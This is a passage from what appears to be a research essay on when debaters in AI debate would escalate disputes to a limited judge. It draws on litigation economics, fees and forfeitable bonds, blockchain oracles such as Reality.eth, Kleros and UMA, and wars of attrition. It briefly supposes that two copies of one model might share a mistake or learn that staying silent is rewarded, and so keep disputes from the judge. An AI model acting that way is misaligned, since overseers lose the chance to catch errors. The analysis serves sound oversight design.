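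With the costs in the running example, the parties go to trial only if the gap exceeds 20 points, so they would try the first case and settle the second. Close cases are more likely to reach trial because a small disagreement about the facts produces a large disagreement about the verdict. As both parties' errors shrink, the plaintiff's success rate at trial approaches 50% if both sides have the same amount at stake.

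If debate works the same way, the judge will mostly hear disputes whose verdict is hard to predict. When the debaters know the right answer, these would be the disputes on which the judge is least reliable. A judge who is right on 80% of a random sample of disputes could be right on perhaps little more than half of those that reach a hearing. Developers would have to measure judge accuracy on escalated disputes rather than on ordinary test questions.

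The result changes when one side knows more than the other. Shavell describes a plaintiff suing for $100,000 who can't tell which of three kinds of defendant she faces. Ten percent of defendants would certainly lose at trial, 60% would lose half the time and 30% would lose one time in five. Each side's trial costs are $10,000. Her best settlement demand is $60,000, which the first two kinds accept and the third refuses. She would win 46% of cases if they all went to trial, but she wins only 20% of those that do. This is more encouraging for debate, because the defendants who insist on a trial have the strongest cases.

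Klerman and Lee consider it well supported that tried cases differ from settled ones, but the direction of the difference varies. In a study of medical malpractice, trials decided 10% of the claims that expert reviewers attributed to a doctor's mistake and 23% of the others. Thirteenth-century English private prosecutions showed the reverse pattern. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even where the parties had settled, and juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in cases that had not settled. A study of New York City lawsuits found almost no difference between the average settlement and the average value of going to trial.

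The prediction of a 50% success rate has less empirical support. Most studies find some other rate, although one found rates very close to 50% where few cases went to trial. Unequal stakes or unequal information could explain the departures from 50%, and researchers often can't tell which is responsible. For example, doctors may win most malpractice trials because a loss would damage their reputations, or because they know better than the patient what happened.

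Larger prizes also make trials more likely, if trial costs stay the same. A ten-percentage-point disagreement about the odds of winning is worth $1,000 in a case over $10,000, and $100,000 in a case over $1 million. Escalation would therefore tend to select claims that matter to debaters. These would be the claims that matter to people only if the developer set each prize in proportion to the harm an error would cause.

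Even then, the number of hearings might be wrong. Shavell points out that litigants don't pay for the judge's salary or the jurors' time, which leads to too many trials. They also ignore the effect of their lawsuits on other people's behavior, which can lead to too few. In one of his examples, an accident costs the victim $1,000, and a $10 precaution would cut the probability of an accident from 10% to 1%. A victim would have to spend $3,000 to sue, so nobody sues and nobody takes the precaution. If victims did sue, the total expected cost would fall from $100 to $70, including both sides' legal costs. A fee for judging time could correct the first problem in AI debate, but it would make the second worse.

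### Why debaters who agree would not bet

Suppose two debaters have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. If Alice thinks she has an 80% chance of winning, Bob thinks he has a 20% chance. Whatever Alice expects to gain from a bet, Bob expects to lose, so they can't both expect to gain. Their estimates add up to 1, so under the condition for a hearing, any positive cost leaves room for a settlement, whether they are certain of the verdict or think it is a coin toss.

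People with different information won't necessarily bet either. If Bob trusts Alice's reasoning, he can infer from her willingness to bet that she may know something he doesn't, and he should lower his estimate. Economists call results of this kind no-trade theorems. They depend on strong assumptions, including that both sides started with the same beliefs and that each can trust the other to reason well.

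These assumptions fit two copies of one AI model unusually well. The copies have the same training, so if they read the same material, they should make the same prediction about the judge. In theory, then, they would never pay for a hearing, even if the question were important and the judge had no idea of the answer. Their agreement could save the judge a lot of time, but they might share a mistake or have learned that staying silent is rewarded.

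Copies can still disagree if the developer gives them different documents, if random choices lead them to reason differently, or if having a side to defend changes their view of the evidence. They might also seek a hearing even when they agree on the odds, because the verdict affects later disputes. Kobayashi and Parker (1998), in *Civil Procedure*, explain that litigants may similarly refuse to settle because a judgment can serve as a precedent.

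For example, suppose Alice and Bob each expect a 50% chance of winning a debate over a prize of 100, and a hearing costs each of them 10. If winning would also bring Bob another 100 in later disputes, a hearing is worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 to him and 40 to Alice. No division of the current prize can give both of them that much, because together they would need 130. This could be common in AI debate, where the same question may come up thousands of times.

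### Debaters who both expect to win

The language models in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* did not behave like debaters with common beliefs. The 2025 experiment paired ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 60 debates on six policy questions, such as whether professors should take part in public advocacy. Each side wrote an opening speech before seeing the other's case, then gave a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both models privately bet from 0 to 100 on their chance of winning.

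Since one side must lose, the models' estimates of their chances of winning should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the openings, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches, so the models became more confident as they read more of the opposing case. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65% on average, with far more variation from person to person.

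The experimenters also ran debates between copies of the same model and told both copies that they were equally capable. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told each copy that it had exactly a 50% chance of winning, confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Making the bets visible to both sides had little effect.

These numbers let us estimate how often such debaters would go to a hearing. After the openings, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 1.46 on average in debates between different models. With a prize of 100, the average pair would choose a hearing over any settlement unless the hearing cost them more than 46 in total. After the closing speeches, that threshold was 67. The experimenters also reported how many debates ended with both sides above 50%, or with one or both above 75%. These counts give a minimum for the share of debates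 that would go to a hearing if it cost each side 10.

| Debaters | Average confidence at the end | Average sum of the two estimates | Debates that would reach a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 83.3% | 1.67 | at least 93% |
| Copies of one model | 75.2% | 1.50 | at least 68% |
| Copies with visible bets | 74.2% | 1.48 | at least 67% |
| Copies told that the odds are even | 57.1% | 1.14 | at least 5% |

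In all 60 debates between different models, both sides finished by putting their own chance of winning above 50%, so a very small cost for escalating would not have prevented any of the hearings. Debates between copies of the same model should never have reached a hearing.

In Christiano's scheme, overconfident debaters would at least lose points for the time they took. A debater that thinks it has a 72.9% chance of winning will spend up to 7.29 points on a ticket worth 10 if it wins. If its real chance is 50%, it loses an average of 2.29 points per bet at that price, so 100 points last for about 44 bets. The scheme would eventually silence such debaters, but by then they would have used the judge's time on disputes they chose because they were overconfident.

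The experiment is limited as evidence about escalation. The bets were only statements of confidence, and no model gained or lost anything from them. The policy questions had no established right answers, so nobody could tell whether the right side was more confident than the wrong side. A panel of AI judges was unreliable and favored the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of debates. The finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on the panel, because the two sides' chances of winning the same debate cannot add up to more than 100%.

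### Newer models

Searches found no repeat of this experiment on newer models, but several later studies asked models to predict their own success at other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they would fail, although Claude models did improve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but turned out badly because those estimates were too high. This supports using stated confidence to predict escalation, since a debater that overrates its chances would probably act on that belief.

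Models differ a good deal in how much they overestimate their chances of success. Some of the AI agents tested in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances before starting computer tasks. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. If a pair of debaters made errors like these, the weaker model would escalate more often than its chances justified.

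Overconfidence on its own might be manageable. If right sides put their chances at 95% instead of the running example's 80%, and wrong sides at 60% instead of 20%, a high enough price could still separate them. Separation becomes very hard if both sides are about equally confident, and some evidence suggests that debate has this effect. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model either discussed a question together or corrected their own answers alone. On one set of hard questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones when it worked alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after debate. With a prize of 100, the model would pay just 1.4 more to defend a correct answer than a wrong one after debate. These copies were trying to reach agreement, though, so the result may not carry over to debaters with opposing goals.

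A high bet may also reflect stubbornness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence better predicted whether it would stick to its answer than whether the answer was right. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and neither ever reported confidence below 60%. A model that defended its earlier answer did not become less confident. The debates still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

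Some simple measures reduce overconfidence. In the 2025 debates, asking each model to consider why its opponent might win limited the rise in confidence to about 3 points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), but the starting level remained high. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate estimates by asking agents to look for bugs in the work instead of simply asking whether it would succeed. Barkan and colleagues found that some models became less overconfident and made better decisions after experiencing failures, while others did not. A debater that lost reward on every bad bet during training would experience many failures, but none of these studies trained models this way.

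Bets could also come from models that have no side to defend. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, models bet an imaginary currency on whether other models had answered mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and bets below 1,000 coins about 74%. Betting did not significantly improve the predictions, but the size of a bet was a useful guide to whether to trust it. A judge could use such bets to decide which disputes to hear, though the bettors, like any outside monitor, might know less than the debaters.

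## Fees and forfeitable bonds as a test of confidence

The overconfident debaters in the 2025 experiment risked nothing by betting high. If a debater has to pay before the judge will listen, overconfidence becomes expensive, and the decision to pay may be evidence about who is right.

Economists call this costly signalling. Accepting a cost reveals something only if doing so is more worthwhile for some people than for others. Every player in a chess tournament might pay the same entry fee, but entering is more worthwhile for those with a good chance at the prize money. The cost of a ten-year guarantee on a washing machine, by contrast, is low for a manufacturer whose machines last and ruinous for one whose machines break down. In AI debate, a fee works like the entry fee and a bond works like the guarantee.

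### Who pays a fee

Suppose one debater can demand a hearing and the other can't block it. In the billing example, the default is to accept that a software change doesn't affect billing, so only the debater that denies this has a reason to escalate. Call this debater the challenger. If it does nothing, it gains nothing. If it pays a fee c, it has a chance p of winning the prize V, so on average it gains

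p × V − c.

It should therefore escalate if p is greater than c/V.

When the default is false, the challenger is the right side and its chance of winning is q. When the default is true, the challenger is the wrong side and its chance is 1 − q. A fee produces separation if the right side finds it worth paying and the wrong side does not:

(1 − q) × V < c < q × V.

In the running example, any fee between 20 and 80 makes escalating worthwhile only for the side that is right. At a fee of 50, the right side gains 30 on average by escalating and the wrong side loses 30. Below 20 both would escalate, and above 80 neither would.

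### Why a bond works better

A challenger that posts a bond b loses it only if it loses the hearing. Its average gain is

p × V − (1 − p) × b,

so it should escalate if p is greater than b/(V + b). In the running example, the right side will post up to 400 and the wrong side only up to 25. Any bond between 25 and 400 separates them, a much wider range than 20 to 80.

A fee of 50 and a bond of 100 both make escalation worthwhile for any challenger with more than an even chance of winning. But the fee costs each side 50, while the bond costs the right side 20 on average and the wrong side 80. With the bond, the right side gains an average of 60 by escalating and the wrong side loses an average of 60, twice as much as with the fee.

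Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time. With a fee of 50, only the debater with the correct answer gains by escalating if the prize is between 62.5 and 250. With a forfeitable bond of 100, the same is true for prizes between 25 and 400. The bond's wider range helps because a developer may not know exactly how much a debater stands to gain.

Bonds also work over a wider range of amounts than fees when debaters are overconfident. If debaters on the right side put their chances at 95% and those on the wrong side at 60%, as in an earlier example, separating them takes a fee between 60 and 95 or a bond between 150 and 1,900.

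These figures assume that the developer keeps lost bonds. Many systems instead make both sides post a bond and give the loser's to the winner. The challenger then needs only a b/(V + 2b) chance of winning. In the running example, every bond above about 33 separates the sides, with no upper limit, because the right side is more likely to win its opponent's bond than to lose its own. The disadvantage is that no bond deters a side that expects to win more often than not, because b/(V + 2b) is always below one half. A bigger bond makes a hearing more attractive to that side.

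### Less accurate judges

The less accurate the judge, the fewer prices can tell the two sides apart.

| Judge accuracy | Fees that separate | Bonds that separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 11 to 900 |
| 0.8 | 20 to 80 | 25 to 400 |
| 0.7 | 30 to 70 | 43 to 233 |
| 0.6 | 40 to 60 | 67 to 150 |
| 0.5 | none | none |

Carro and colleagues measured 57.6% accuracy for human judges. At that accuracy, the range is 42 to 58 for fees and 74 to 136 for bonds. The range disappears at 50% accuracy. Below 50%, fees and bonds select the wrong debaters, as any bond between 11 and 900 would in the factoring example.

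Because judges may do worse on escalated disputes than on test questions, a developer could easily set the price too high. A developer who expects an accuracy of 0.8 might choose a bond of 300. If the accuracy is actually 0.7, debaters who are right will not post a bond above 233, so no justified challenges will be made. A bond equal to the prize, or a fee of half the prize, is safer because both are in the separating range whenever the judge is better than a coin toss, provided the debaters know their chances.

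### Matching demand to the judge's time

The price that most safely separates the two sides may still produce more challenges than the judge can hear. Suppose there are 1,000 possible challenges, each with a prize of 100, and their chances of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the judge has 50 slots, the price must exclude every challenge with less than a 95% chance of winning to fill them exactly. That takes a fee of 95, or a bond of 1,900, since 1,900/(100 + 1,900) is 0.95. For n possible challenges, k slots and a prize of V, the fee is V × (1 − k/n) and the bond is V × (n/k − 1).

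The judge would uphold about 49 of the 50 challenges. The challengers would pay 4,750 in fees, or lose an average of 2,375 in forfeited bonds.

These prices would also exclude many good challenges. Another 450 have between a 50% and a 95% chance of being upheld, and the judge would uphold about 326 of them. Many would be justified but hard to prove, such as a challenge about a subtle flaw in an experiment or a risk that depends on incomplete evidence. If every side that was right had the same 80% chance of winning, as in the running example, a fee of 95 would leave all 50 slots empty.

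A lottery would let some of these challenges reach the judge. The developer could set the fee at 50, draw 50 of the 500 willing challengers at random and charge only those. The judge would then uphold about 37 or 38 challenges instead of 49, but a challenge with a 60% chance of success would be as likely to be drawn as one with a 99% chance.

When prizes are unequal, a fee can also admit a wrong side and keep out a right one. A wrong side with a 20% chance of winning a prize of 1,000 expects 200 from a hearing, so it will pay a fee of 95. A right side with a 90% chance of winning a prize of 100 expects only 90, so it won't. A bond of 1,900 would deter the wrong side, which would forfeit 1,520 on average for an expected prize of 200, but it would also deter the right side, which would forfeit 190 on average for an expected prize of 90.

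A developer who gives lost bonds to the winner can't clear the queue by raising the bond, because at least the 500 challengers with better than even odds will still come forward for the 50 slots. Challengers would also need to afford the bond, and a bond of 1,900 is nineteen times the prize.

### The temptation to skip the hearing

The judge needs to hear disputes even under perfect separation, when only right sides escalate and payment alone shows who is right. A hearing takes time and, with an accuracy of 0.8, produces the wrong verdict one time in five. But if the judge ruled for the challenger without one, a wrong side could pay a fee of 50 and collect 100. Wrong sides would then escalate too, and payment would no longer show who is right.

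The judge doesn't have to hear every dispute to prevent this. Suppose the judge hears a random share h of the escalated disputes and rules for the challenger in the rest, returning any bond. A wrong challenger wins unless the judge hears the case and decides correctly, so its chance of winning is 1 − 0.8h. A right challenger's chance is 1 − 0.2h. With fewer hearings, the price of escalating has to be higher, but right challengers can also afford to pay more.

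| Share of escalations heard | Fees that separate | Bonds that separate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 to 80 | 25 to 400 |
| 50% | 60 to 90 | 150 to 900 |
| 10% | 92 to 98 | 1,150 to 4,900 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 were false and the judge had 50 slots. With a bond of 300 and a 50% chance of a hearing, all 100 challengers of false claims would escalate, and no challenger of a true claim would. The judge would hear 50 challenges and uphold 40, and the other 50 would succeed automatically. This would correct 90 false claims, compared with 40 if only challenges that win a hearing succeed.

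The arrangement is risky if debaters misjudge their chances. Suppose debaters on the wrong side think they would win 60% of hearings. They would then consider a bond of 300 worthwhile and challenge all 900 true claims. Accepting half of these challenges without a hearing would overturn 450 true claims.

It also requires the judge to keep holding hearings that look unnecessary. A judge who decided case by case, and cared only about accuracy, would hear a dispute only if the challenger had at least a 20% chance of being wrong. With a fee of 50 and enough slots, about 25 wrong sides would therefore join the 100 right sides in escalating, and the judge would make about 25 mistakes and hold 78 hearings. A judge who promised to hear 62.5% of escalations, and kept the promise, would deter all the wrong sides, make 12 or 13 mistakes and hold 62 or 63 hearings.

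Balzer and Schneider (2018), in *Managing A Conflict*, found a related problem in settling lawsuits. Each party in their model knows privately whether it is strong, meaning that it can produce evidence cheaply, or weak. An arbitrator asks both parties which they are and tries to settle the case before it reaches court. When the arbitrator can't settle every case, the rule that leads to the fewest trials sends even two weak parties to court some of the time. If the arbitrator always settled when both admitted to being weak, a weak party could pretend to be strong and, if the case went to court anyway, take advantage of an opponent who had prepared for a strong rival.

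A developer could make the promise credible by having a program draw cases at random, with no option to cancel a hearing. A credible promise might matter less during training, since debaters learn from how often hearings actually happen. But if the developer gradually stopped holding hearings, the debaters could learn that too.

### Rising bonds on Reality.eth

Reality.eth is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that people use to get answers to factual questions, for instance to settle a bet. It combines bonds with a fee for a hearing. William George, a researcher at the dispute-resolution project Kleros, describes the procedure in *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer*, which uses an earlier name for Reality.eth:

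1. Someone asks a question, sets a countdown and names an arbitrator. They can also offer a reward.
2. Anyone can answer by posting a bond.
3. Anyone can replace that answer by posting at least twice the last bond, which restarts the countdown.
4. If the countdown runs out, the last answer stands. Whoever gave it collects the reward and the bonds behind the wrong answers, less a deduction if someone else gave the same answer earlier.

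At any point after the first answer, anyone can pay the arbitrator to decide the question. The arbitrator keeps the fee whatever the result. If the ruling confirms the current answer, the person who gave it collects. If the ruling changes it, the person who paid for arbitration collects the bond behind the wrong answer.

Suppose arbitration costs 300. Alice gives a false answer with a bond of 10, Bob corrects it with 20, and they keep doubling until Alice's false answer has a bond of 640. Bob thinks the arbitrator will agree with him 80% of the time, so paying for a ruling wins him an average of 512 of Alice's money, for a fee of 300. When Alice's bond was only 160, he would have lost money even with certain victory. If Bob's answer were the current one and Alice expected to win only 20% of the time, she would need his bond to exceed 1,500 before arbitration paid. (This ignores the reward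 and the earlier bonds.)

In general, arbitration is worth buying when the opponent's bond is larger than the fee divided by the chance of winning. Reality.eth's *Arbitrators*, a guide for developers, puts this more simply, saying that people can be expected to request arbitration only after the bond they could win has grown larger than the fee, so arbitrators can charge enough to do a thorough job. Bob could instead double the bond again and hope Alice gives up.

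If a false answer replaces a correct one and the arbitrator rejects it, the money goes to the person who paid for arbitration, not the person who first gave the correct answer. The guide explains that the same person could have posted both answers. A liar could post the truth from one account with a small bond, then a lie from another with a larger one. If the arbitrator caught the lie and paid the first account, the liar would get the money back and would have risked very little.

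### Jurors who might not look

Kleros is one of the arbitrators available on Reality.eth. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) explain in *Kleros* that a random draw selects jurors in proportion to the tokens they have deposited. Jurors whose votes match the final ruling share the fees and part of the other jurors' deposits. Jurors therefore earn money by predicting how other jurors will vote. The designers expect the truth to be the easiest answer for strangers to agree on.

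When George wrote his account, a Reality.eth dispute went straight to about 500 jurors with no further appeal, because the rising bonds already served as appeals. In Kleros's current developer documentation, each application chooses a court and a number of jurors in advance, with five jurors given as an example.

In this system, a vote always takes place once someone has paid, but jurors can still vote without reviewing the evidence. If they believe that only people who are right will pay a large arbitration fee, voting for whoever paid would save them work and would probably match the majority. Kleros reported in its 2026 update that it was studying ways to discourage "lazy voting", meaning voting without carefully reviewing the evidence. The methods under study use the other jurors' assessments of a case to set how much of each juror's deposit is at risk.

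The available counts of Kleros disputes don't show how many came from Reality.eth or how many rulings led to appeals. The same update lists 508 disputes in Kleros's Curation Court, 235 of them in 2025, but that court decides what belongs on public lists, such as labels for blockchain addresses. In an earlier grant application, Kleros reported a total of over 2,000 disputes on two blockchains.

### UMA and the $750 bond

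There is much more data on UMA, whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputes. Traders on Polymarket buy shares that pay $1 each if an event happens, so somebody has to establish whether it did. According to Polymarket's rules, a person can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. The outcome stands unless someone challenges it within two hours by posting the same amount. The first challenge leads to a new proposal, and a challenge to that one sends the question to the token holders, who vote after a day or two of debate.

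According to Polymarket's guide to disputes, the winner gets its bond back plus half of the loser's. A challenger with no other interest in the market therefore risks its $750 bond to gain $375, and can expect to profit only if its chance of winning is more than two-thirds.

For a trader with a lot of money in the market, the bond is a minor expense. Someone who would gain $100,000 from a different outcome should risk the $750 bond if the chance of getting that outcome is above about 0.7%. If the vote were right 80% of the time, deterring this trader from defending a false answer would take a bond of about $28,600. The bond is also the same for very different prizes. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace deal.

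Few people challenge, even though the price is low. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's disputes from blockchain records up to November 2025. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, published a larger count through August 2026. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* used Polymarket's own list of events, not individual proposals.

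| Source | Period | Total | Disputed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* | to October 2025 | 140,582 events | 558 | 0.4% |
| Nechepurenko | to November 2025 | 159,447 proposals | 1,604 | 1.0% |
| Jia and colleagues | to August 2026 | 2,123,464 proposals | 4,334 | 0.2% |

UMA reports that people dispute 2% of the answers proposed across all the questions its oracle is asked to settle, and that more than 80% of those disputes are about answers proposed too early. That would mean people contest the substance of only about 0.4% of answers.

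Of the 1,604 disputes Nechepurenko counted, only 253, or about one for every 630 proposals, came in a later round, after an earlier dispute had already restarted the process. In most versions of the system, settling a question after a later-round dispute took a median of about three to four days.

### What the counts can and cannot show

These figures show that a default backed by bonds can settle a very large number of questions while sending only a few to a vote, but not that the $750 bond is what keeps weak challenges away. Most Polymarket questions, such as who won a match, have obvious answers, and a trader who has lost such a bet may have almost no chance of overturning the result. The people proposing outcomes also seem competent. In Polymarket's newest system at the time, one blockchain address made 45% of proposals in November 2025, and 99.9% of the first proposals that Nechepurenko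 could check matched the final outcome.

A low dispute rate doesn't show that the unchallenged answers are true. People may leave an answer alone because it is right, because nobody checked it, or because too little money depended on it. A disputed answer may still be true. Nechepurenko points out that the records don't show when the evidence for an answer became public, so they can't be used to tell whether a proposal was early or late.

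For *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA vote records from before June 2026. The final decision was "too early" in 54% of them, yes in 25%, no in 19% and unknown in 2%. Polymarket pays the challenger when a vote ends in "too early" or "unknown", so if its rules applied to all of these votes, challengers won at least 56% of them. The winners of the yes and no votes can't be determined, because the records don't include the answer the challenger opposed. The total is far higher than Nechepurenko's 253 later-round disputes, so the two figures must cover different things, and dividing one by the other would not give an appeal rate.

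None of these counts measures q, because the vote itself determines the official answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from March 2025, when a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. A challenger objected, but the final result was still "yes", so this looks like a failed challenge in the dispute records.

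The voters may not be neutral. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which The Defiant summarized, found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The language models had no such stake, and they matched up to 232 of 259 UMA rulings. That agreement is some reassurance about ordinary cases, though the models and the voters may have relied on the same news reports.

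Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond to have it reviewed by trusted people. The reviewers could take the deposits of voters who had supported a false answer. Voters would also be paid more when the evidence takes longer to check, since they may not read it carefully if doing so loses them money. In simulations based on past markets and an intermediate estimate of the cost of checking evidence, rewards of about $120 or less per market were enough for 99% of the markets the system accepted. The method doesn't cover questions with no clear answer, such as whether the Ukrainian president's jacket counted as a suit.

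A developer of AI debate could measure judge accuracy more directly by including some disputes with known answers among those that debaters can escalate. The developer could also use these disputes to check whether debaters who are right pay to escalate more often than those who are wrong.

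## Wars of attrition: the side that holds out longest

On Reality.eth, Alice and Bob can keep doubling their bonds until one of them gives up. The other's answer then stands, although no arbitrator has looked at it. A debate could work similarly. Each debater would pay a fee for every minute it kept a dispute open, and the first to concede would lose. This would take very little of the judge's time and would give the right result if the right side usually held out longer.

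Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. Both sides use up resources for as long as the fight lasts, and neither recovers them. John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and other disputes, as *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) recounts.

### When both sides know the stakes

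Suppose winning is worth 100 to Alice and 50 to Bob, perhaps because a win would also help Alice in other disputes. Each loses 1 for every minute they hold out, and they both know all this. Neither should hold out and then quit at a time the other can predict. If Bob knew that Alice would quit at minute 20, he would wait until then, so she would do better to quit at the start and avoid losing 20. If they both hold out, each must therefore quit at a random time.

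Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, works out how often. If Bob concedes at a rate of λ_B per minute, waiting a short time dt gains Alice 100 × λ_B × dt on average and costs her dt. If the gain were larger than the cost she would never quit, and if it were smaller she would quit at once. She is willing to do either only if λ_B is 1/100, so Bob must concede at a rate of 1% per minute. By the same reasoning, Alice must concede at a rate of 1/50, or 2% per minute. For a cost of c per minute and prizes V_A and V_B, the rates are

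λ_A = c / V_B and λ_B = c / V_A.

Alice concedes at twice Bob's rate, so she wins only one time in three, although winning is worth twice as much to her. Each side's rate depends on the other side's prize. Bob has less to gain, so he keeps fighting only if Alice is quite likely to give up soon. The average fight lasts 33 minutes and takes 33 from each side. Alice's one-third chance of 100 and Bob's two-thirds chance of 50 are also worth 33 each, so neither side gains on average.

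Levin finds this result strange, and Gieczewski (2023) calls it implausible in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*. It is also only one of the possible outcomes. If Alice is sure that Bob will never concede, she should quit immediately, and then his determination costs him nothing. The same holds with the roles reversed. Neither side wastes money in these equilibria, but the theory doesn't determine which one to expect, so Alice might always win, never win, or win a third of the time.

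### A debater that might never concede

The game has a more sensible solution if we change it slightly, giving each side a small chance, say 1%, of being a debater that never concedes. The longer the fight goes on without a concession, the more each side suspects that its opponent is such a debater.

At the rates above, Alice would concede within about 230 minutes if she was ever going to, and Bob within about 460. But once Alice had passed that point, Bob would know that she would never concede, and he would have no reason to stay. Both sides must therefore reach this point at the same time. Levin shows that this happens only if Bob is very likely to concede at the very start. With z_A and z_B as the chances that Alice and Bob never concede, and equal costs, the probability that Bob quits at once is

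1 − z_B / z_A^(V_B/V_A).

Even a tiny chance of meeting an opponent that never gives up makes the side with less at stake nearly always quit immediately. If each side has a 1% chance of never giving up, the side with less at stake quits immediately 90% of the time. If each has a 0.01% chance, this rises to 99%.

Gieczewski gets a similar result in a model where the costs of fighting change over time and both sides can see the changes. Each side fights until conditions turn too far against it. As these changes become very slow, the side with the larger prize relative to its costs wins at once.

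### When the stakes are private

A debater may not know how much its opponent has at stake. Suppose each side knows its own stake, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Sides with little at stake drop out early, so the longer an opponent stays in, the more it is likely to have at stake.

If both sides follow the same strategy, there is a longest time T(v) that a side with stake v will hold out. To beat opponents whose stakes lie between v and v + dv, it must hold out for an extra T′(v) dv. The chance that a remaining opponent falls in this range is h(v) dv, where h, the *hazard rate*, is the density of stakes at v divided by the share of stakes above v. The extra time is just worth paying for when T′(v) = v × h(v), and so

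T(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x h(x) dx.

If stakes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, h(x) = 1/(1 − x) and T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v). All values in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Stake | Longest time it will hold out, at 1 per minute | Chance of winning | Average amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 minutes | 25% | 3 |
| 50 | 19 minutes | 50% | 12.5 |
| 75 | 64 minutes | 75% | 28 |
| 90 | 140 minutes | 90% | 40.5 |
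| 99 | 362 minutes | 99% | 49 |

A side with a stake of 90 may end up paying 140, more than it could win. It keeps going because, at each moment, the money already spent cannot be recovered and the chance that the opponent is about to quit justifies one more minute. The opponent usually quits much earlier, so the average payment is only 40.5. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, prove that the time a side will hold out starts at zero for the lowest possible stake and grows without limit as the stake approaches the highest possible.

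In this equilibrium, the side with more at stake always wins. But *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) describes a family of other equilibria for the same evenly spread stakes. In one, Alice with a stake of 50 outlasts Bob whenever his stake is below 67, only because they both expect her to be more aggressive.

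### Perceived strength

*Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) tries three small changes to the game to find out which equilibrium to expect. Each side might have a small chance of being unable to quit. The winner might be penalized for part of the time it had planned to hold out, even though the fight ended sooner. Or there might be a time limit, after which a random draw decides the winner. Under each change, planning to hold out almost forever has a downside, and only one equilibrium remains.

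If both sides' stakes are drawn from the same distribution, the side with the higher stake wins. But the sides may differ in *perceived strength*, meaning what each side believes about the other's stake before the fight begins. Myatt finds that in this case, as the change to the game shrinks towards nothing, the side that looks weaker almost always concedes immediately, even if its actual stake is higher.

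A side's perceived strength depends on how likely it is to have a very high stake. Myatt compares the two sides' hazard rates at the top of the range of stakes, where a lower rate means that extreme stakes are more likely. Only a side with a very high stake would follow through on a threat to hold out for a very long time. If Alice is far more likely than Bob to have such a stake, her threat is more believable, so Bob quits, which benefits Alice even when her stake happens to be low.

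This is why uncertainty about a player helps that player. Suppose Alice's stake follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, while Bob's has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Bob has the higher stake about two-thirds of the time. But Alice is about 200 times as likely to have a stake above 100, and over 200,000 times as likely to have one above 120. Bob therefore looks weaker, and in Myatt's limit he quits at once. In debate, the rule would favor a debater whose costs or interest in later disputes were hard for its opponent to estimate.

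*The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) confirms that small differences in perceived strength have large effects when the game has a deadline. The weaker side concedes quickly, and its concession becomes instant as the deadline approaches infinity. But the deadline has to be very distant for the concession to be close to instant, so in practice the weaker side would still have a small chance of winning. In an example from the 2005 paper, the stakes average 1 for the stronger side and 2/3 for the weaker, and the time limit is 10. A weaker side with its median stake has a 37% chance of having the higher stake, and it wins 15% of the time.

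### Equal stakes in a debate

None of these results depends on who is right. Truth could still matter if the side that is right had more at stake, but debate is zero-sum, so both sides have the same amount at stake. Suppose both debaters know which of them is right and that the judge is right 80% of the time.

If the side that holds out longest wins without a hearing, winning is worth 100 to each side. The judge never examines the claim, so being right does not help. If both sides fight, each concedes at a rate of 1% per minute and wins half the time. On average, the fight lasts 50 minutes and the two sides together spend as much as the prize is worth.

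The debaters could instead fight over whether a hearing takes place. If the default favors the wrong side, a hearing is worth 80 to the right side, as before. The wrong side has as much to lose, because a hearing cuts its expected payoff from 100 to 20. If the default favors the right side, each side has 20 at stake. In general, if the challenger has a chance p of winning a hearing, the hearing is worth p × V to the challenger and lowers its opponent's expected payoff by the same amount.

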